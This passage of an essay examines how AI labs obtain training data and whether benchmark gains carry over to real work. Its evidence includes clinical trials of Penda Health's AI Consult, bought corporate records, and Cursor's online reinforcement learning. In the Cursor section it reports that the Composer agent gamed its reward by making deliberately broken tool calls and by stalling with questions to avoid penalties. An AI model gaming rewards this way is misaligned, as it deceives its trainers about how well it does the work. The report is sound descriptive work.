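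Mercor also has a stake in these results, since it sells more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the same expert network writes these tasks and builds the company's tests. A model trained on the tasks may learn professional work, the preferences of Mercor's experts, or both. Only results from outside Mercor's network could distinguish between them.

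### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool in the patient record system that let them click a button to ask a language model for feedback on a visit.

Penda's quality team checked the tool's advice in 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none harmful. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on.

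In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and checks each stage of every visit. A green mark means no concern. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow bell and must read a red alert before continuing, but they still make every decision.

Getting this to work took a lot of adjustment. Penda first planned to check a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to the moment a clinician finishes typing in an important field. In another early version, closing one red alert could trigger the next check before the clinician had finished writing, causing a series of pointless pop-ups. Penda also had to relax its standard for a complete medical history because the model kept raising alerts over missing details. The details were reasonable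 to ask for, but acting on every alert would have changed how clinicians record histories too drastically.

Penda and OpenAI then studied 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had the tool, which used GPT-4o without further training and with a prompt from Penda containing local guidelines and examples. Independent physicians reviewed the notes for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

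The benefit grew after an initial period of use. During that period, Penda kept changing the tool in response to clinicians' comments, and afterwards it began actively helping them understand the tool and encouraging them to use it. Both may have contributed. Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it, since the share of their visits that initially produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

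The error figures warrant caution for two reasons. The physicians judged written notes, and a tool that reminds clinicians to write things down can improve the notes more than the care. Several of the study's authors also work for OpenAI or Penda. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the measured benefit was larger than in the physicians' ratings, with 22% fewer treatment errors. The physicians' lower figure is safer to use, given what happens when language models grade medical answers in training.

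In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What happened to the patients?

A later trial at Penda used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The tool again used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026).

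| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Comparison | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians without the tool |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; no significant difference |

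The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the split of patients between the two groups of clinicians varied by clinic. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. If such clinics had sicker patients, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

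The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That would be worth having for a tool that cost four cents per patient, but the trial was too small to confirm it. It had about 4,700 patients in each group. A trial would need roughly 10,800 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more than that because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

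The tool did improve the written record. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Clinicians with the tool were a little less likely to identify patients at risk of diabetes.

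Both studies used GPT-4o, an old model, so they provide little evidence about the value of expert data bought since then. On the simplified accounting tasks described above, GPT-4o scored close to zero, while the leading models now score at or near 100%. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after the decision is useless. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, so even a quickly run trial can describe a model that labs replaced long ago. A newer model might have given better advice, but it would have helped only if clinicians followed it.

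### Why tests and field results differ

A model can do well on a test and still change little at work. It may lack a skill that the test doesn't measure, or the software around it may suit the work poorly. People may ignore its advice, and rules may limit what it can do. Of these problems, better training data directly addresses only the missing skill.

Missing skill is part of the gap. GDPval's prompts contain all the context a model needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. APEX-Agents leaves some of the context in the simulated office's emails and documents. Although the instructions mentioned this, Bennett and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the office's messages in only about 15% of runs. Kimi K3 did much better on tasks where it searched. A lab could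 probably use suitable practice tasks to teach models to search.

Models are also less dependable than their average scores suggest. In the September results from Bennett and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading models, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of tasks. A model that usually succeeds can save an analyst time, but someone has to check every attempt if nobody knows which ones failed.

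The rest of the job limits the benefit even when a model's work is good. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers and found that core activities took up 47% of their time. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Suppose that a professional asks a model to do each seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time per task is:

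**expected hours = 1 + (share of results rejected × 7)**

In a 40-hour week, core activities take 18.8 hours. The saving depends on how often the model's work is acceptable:

| Share of results accepted | Expected hours per task | Hours saved in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 88% | 1.8 | 13.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 16.1 |

Even a model that never failed would save only 40% of the week in this example. Most of the remaining time goes to work that the tests leave out. The example is also generous, because it assumes that a model can take on every core activity and that checking always catches a bad result. This helps explain why benchmark scores have soared while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth, which is the puzzle Barton starts from. Brand and Burnham similarly expect models that score highly on such tests to change professional work without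 automating whole jobs, with professionals spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

The first version of AI Consult gave good advice, but its poor fit with the work held it back. Penda improved the tool by changing when it gave advice and how it interrupted people, without retraining GPT-4o. Paying physicians to write another thousand rubrics would not have fixed badly timed pop-ups.

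In the randomised trial, clinicians still often didn't fully follow the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. A better model might earn more trust over time, but these clinicians often turned down advice that was already sound. About 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinic couldn't simply tell its staff to follow every alert.

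Restricting an AI agent's tools can lower its performance even when the model is the same. Many companies allow only approved tools because an agent that can run any command could do a lot of damage. Mak and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated software company, where it completed 50.6% of tasks with free use of a command line and 24.1% with a fixed list of tools. Better-designed tools might recover some of that loss, but a company that saw only the lower figure could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill.

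Deployed agents have generally had little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies, found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. APEX-Agents allows up to 250. Practitioners named reliability as their main development difficulty, so the limits on deployed agents probably reflect doubts about the models as well as rules and liability. The survey predates the models of late 2026, and companies may since have become more willing to let agents work alone.

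Penda's studies can't show how far such doubts are justified in medicine, because clinical officers examined every patient and made every decision. Michigan Public describes one clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through a stethoscope while examining a baby and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a congenital heart defect. The model couldn't listen to the baby's heart and could only work from what she typed.

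## Can bought data replace what a system learns from being used?

Penda learned that its alerts came at an awkward moment only after clinicians started using them. A panel of physicians could not have told Penda this beforehand, because none of them had used the tool. But most of what professionals learn on the job predates AI tools, and a lab can pay people who already know it.

### What a lab can buy

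| What real use teaches | Can a lab buy it? | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| General working methods | Largely | Professionals who have used them for years |
| Rare cases | In part | Professionals who remember them, and old records |
| One firm's practices | Only from that firm | Its files and the people who have worked there |
| Delayed outcomes | Hardly | Old records, which cover only what people did |
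| Users' reactions to a model | Hardly | People who are using that model |

A former banker can show a model how to build a merger workbook, since the method is much the same at every bank. People find it harder to write down what they do without thinking. A Chinese newspaper article, 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), gives the example of an IT fault. The ticket records only that an employee can't log in, while the engineers discuss the cause in a chat, send the solution by email and leave the repair in the code history. An engineer who wrote up the case from memory would probably leave out the wrong guesses, but the chat keeps them, so old records can add to what experts supply.

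Experts can also pool their experience of rare cases. Suppose a complication affects one patient in 10,000. A physician who sees 4,000 patients a year for 25 years would meet it about ten times, and a panel of 100 such physicians would have met it about 1,000 times. A single hospital could take decades to see that many cases. But the panel has no experience of failures that the model itself causes. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor infer that its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

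Knowledge of one firm's practices is the hardest kind to buy in bulk. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that models lack knowledge of both how a task is done and how a specific company does it, and that an agent without both kinds will fail in production. Mercor has a commercial interest in this claim, because it sells the first kind of knowledge to labs and helps companies test models on the second. The distinction is still sound. A former employee can describe one bank's approval rules, but the rules may have changed since they left, and other banks have different ones.

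Old records include some delayed results, such as hospital readmissions, but they cover only what people actually did. They can't show how a patient would have done on a different drug that a model would have chosen. Comparing many similar patients helps, but physicians may give a stronger drug to sicker patients, which can make the better drug look worse.

### Does feedback from real use limit the pace?

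Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limits how fast a system can learn from being used in consequential work. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving produced better data for improving the technology. This took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

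Such rounds are slow because they require so many cases. To be 95% sure that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases in a row without one. After a substantial change to the system, much of that evidence may no longer apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to less dangerous work. Even in booking travel or serving customers, mistakes are serious enough that agents can't simply learn by trial and error. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each sector and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Privacy concerns make it harder to pool what different organisations learn. New discoveries about drugs or economic policy often require experiments on people, which societies won't allow AI developers to run at great speed.

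The counterargument is that people have already been through many of these loops, and labs can buy the results. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, reported Foody's account that companies such as Goldman Sachs don't want to give labs the data to automate their business, so labs hire people who used to work there. Mercor tells contractors not to upload their former employers' documents, though Foody conceded that breaches were possible at Mercor's scale.

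Labs and their suppliers have also begun to buy the documents themselves. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million for the corporate data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, beating Mercor. According to a later court filing reported in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), the data included about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million items from the messaging service Teams, 91 million other files and 30 million lines of code. Leaving out the code, Google paid about 0.4 cents per item, while an expert-written task costs at least $200. The price per item doesn't include the cost of turning the emails into tasks.

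Companies that are still operating get offers too. Brokers have proposed one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). But the founder of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover, turned down Mercor and several similar buyers, 科创板日报 reports. Mercor had offered up to $300,000 for the company's records.

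How much a model learns from such records is unclear. No company has released tests comparing them with other training data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether the practices of a company that went out of business are the best preparation for succeeding at another company. That is a fair worry if the model is meant to learn strategy, but it matters less for daily tasks, because a bankrupt airline's IT department may have worked well.

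Old records can also mislead a model by containing the decision it is supposed to reach by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That is an excellent clue in old records, but at the bedside it is available only after the physician suspects sepsis. A lab that trains on a company's old files could make the same mistake, because those files often contain such decisions.

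Labs can probably use bought data to skip much of the time a profession took to work out its methods, but not the time needed to check whether a model applies them safely. How long that checking takes depends on whether someone can catch a mistake before it takes effect. A self-driving car's error takes effect at once, whereas a lawyer can read a draft before filing it, so a law firm can collect thousands of corrections without harming a client. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes can't be reversed or are hard to notice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they give other reasons to expect slow economic effects, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Bought data helps little with those.

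### How Cursor trains on its users

Software development is the opposite case, since users react within seconds and can undo most mistakes. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, says it trains its Tab model on those reactions. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025).

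A suggestion that nobody wants is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts:

**expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25**

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. The model scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains the next version on them. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

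The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. A hired programmer could write good suggestions for the model to imitate, but would struggle to say how often millions of other programmers want to be interrupted.

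By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore turns billions of tokens of real use into rewards, updates the model, checks that it hasn't got worse, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

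Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both faults. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, since users who need working code will notice. But users don't notice everything within the hour or so that Composer typically waits for feedback, so an edit that causes a security hole six months later still counts as a success.

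### Why one user's data is too little

Patel argues that Cursor Tab works because it learns the same thing from every user, namely which edits people accept. Each update to a model's weights extracts little from each example, so products that learn from use have had to pool data from huge numbers of people. Pooling doesn't help with knowledge specific to one workplace, such as who has to approve a change or which database nobody trusts. A new employee may learn a lot from a single session, but one session provides too little data to make a model more capable through ordinary training.

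A model can learn quickly from text in its context, but keeping everything there takes a lot of memory. Patel gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens of one user's history would take up about 320 gigabytes. In pretraining, the model's weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. This comparison covers only storage, and much of what the context holds may be redundant, but it shows why a company can't let every user's context grow for years.

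### On-policy self-distillation

One proposed remedy is to move what the model learned in a session into its weights. In distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher. In self-distillation the same model plays both parts, but the teacher sees extra information. The method is "on-policy" if the student trains on answers it wrote itself. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the extra information:

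1. The model answers a request in the ordinary way.
2. The user replies, perhaps with a complaint.
3. The same model receives the request together with the reply, and calculates how probable each token of its original answer would now be. It doesn't need to write a new answer.
4. A comparison of the two probabilities gives each token its own advantage.
5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in situations where the model hasn't yet seen any reply.

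The advantage is:

**advantage of a token = ln(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)**

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token in the answer | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
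|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| the comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

Training leaves "YES" almost unchanged and discourages the comma, which is where the answer began to go wrong. Basic GRPO would have given every token the same advantage. It also needs a grader and a group of attempts. This method needs neither, so a lab can use a conversation that happened only once. If the user changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing.

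Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Other models had written the answers, so this test wasn't strictly on-policy. The conversations also came from a collection selected for useful feedback. With a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller and the score on mathematics and coding fell by 0.6 points.

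A second experiment addresses Patel's doubt about single users. After 50 interactions with one user who liked short, casual answers, a small Qwen model's responses beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. Many people send a chatbot 50 messages in a week or two. However, another language model played the user and judged the answers. A preference for short answers is also much easier to learn than how a bank approves loans.

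*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to work experience. A model attempted each of 749 software tasks several times, with its earlier attempts and the resulting error messages in view. The researchers then trained it to make the same choices without that record. Their version isn't on-policy, because the model being trained learns from choices made with the record in view, instead of from its own choices without it.

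| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No experience of the task | 5.3% |
| Record of earlier attempts in context | 76.4% |
| After fine-tuning directly on the record | 8.0% |
| After RL, with 9.6 times as many attempts | 17.7% |
| After distillation, with no record in context | 51.4% |

Distillation kept about 65% of the gain from having the record in view ((51.4 − 5.3) ÷ (76.4 − 5.3) ≈ 0.65). Fine-tuning kept almost none, which fits Patel's point that memorising a transcript of the day is a poor way to get better at a job. The model had already attempted these tasks, so the scores measure how well it retained experience, not how well it can apply that experience to new tasks, which a new employee also has to do.

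A lab usually can't let a model retry tasks inside a customer's systems. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works from records alone. The model writes down general lessons from past sessions, and self-distillation then moves those lessons into its weights. Once deployed again, the improved model produces better records for the next round. Scores rose over successive rounds, but the tests used two simple puzzle games and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Each round also used at least 1,280 playthroughs, far more than most users would supply.

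At least one commercial product, Cursor's Composer 2.5, was trained using on-policy self-distillation. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that engineers inserted short hints at the point where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of available tools after it had tried to call a missing one. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for that step. This corrected specific habits across all users but didn't teach the model how any one customer works.

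Patel notes that once the student makes an error, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the comparison stops being useful. Having the teacher rewrite the attempt from that point might fix this. A more basic limit is that the teacher has only the information revealed in the session. If a patient has to return to hospital afterwards, somebody there would have to connect the return with the model's advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish an honest correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

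The same technique can make bought data more useful. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration instead of a user's reply. The student learned new tasks better than with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot less of what it could already do.

### What labs do besides buying

Labs already train on some of their users' conversations. Anthropic used to set itself apart from competitors by not training on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Under its August 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic can train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allow it, and keep that data for five years. A current Anthropic help page gives the same condition and adds that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve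 its enforcement.

The change doesn't cover Anthropic's business, government and education products, or companies that build on its models through an API (a direct software connection). Under these terms, a lawyer who works alone on a Pro plan may contribute training data, but a large firm on a business plan doesn't. The labs' own business customers may therefore be using the models every day for much of the work that the labs pay former bankers and lawyers to recreate.

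AI companies also partner with software companies, which know their products' odd cases better than outside contractors do. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with the shopping company Shopify, the payment company Stripe, and health services. The terms aren't public, but Barber and Denain think these partners often help create environments or tasks. Not all companies cooperate. Amazon, for example, has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site.

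In May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI set up companies to place engineers with customers. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) explains that using its Claude models in a business requires deep familiarity with how that business runs. In Anthropic's example, engineers sit down with the clinicians of a group of medical practices and build tools around the way they already work. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Deployment Company, a partnership with 19 investment and consulting firms, would start with more than $4 billion in investment. About 150 engineers and specialists would join from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. Buying a second firm would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

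Goldman Sachs, Foody's example of a firm with reason to keep its data from labs, is a founding partner in both ventures. It may still keep its files private, and neither lab mentions training models on customers' data in its announcement. But OpenAI expects the work to help it learn faster and apply successful solutions elsewhere. An engineer who sees a model fail at ten insurers can report the kind of failure without taking any documents, and the lab can then commission tasks to train the model to avoid it.

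Suppliers of expert data are moving into the same market. Foody writes that Mercor now builds tests from ordinary companies' workflows and helps them post-train open models, using the same experts and methods it uses for labs. If many companies do this, more of their private knowledge will end up in models they control, where the leading labs can't learn from it, and experts will have more paid work.

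So far, learning from use has mostly supplemented built and bought tasks. Cursor has an unusually rich supply of user reactions, yet it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. User reactions can show what a model gets wrong, and a built task then lets it practise that problem thousands of times. Use competes more directly with bought data when labs want to know which of two answers people prefer, because users can show this at no extra cost. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and distil what it learned into the shared model. Use would then be the main source of improvement, but in his account training on built tasks first has to make the agent competent enough to employ.
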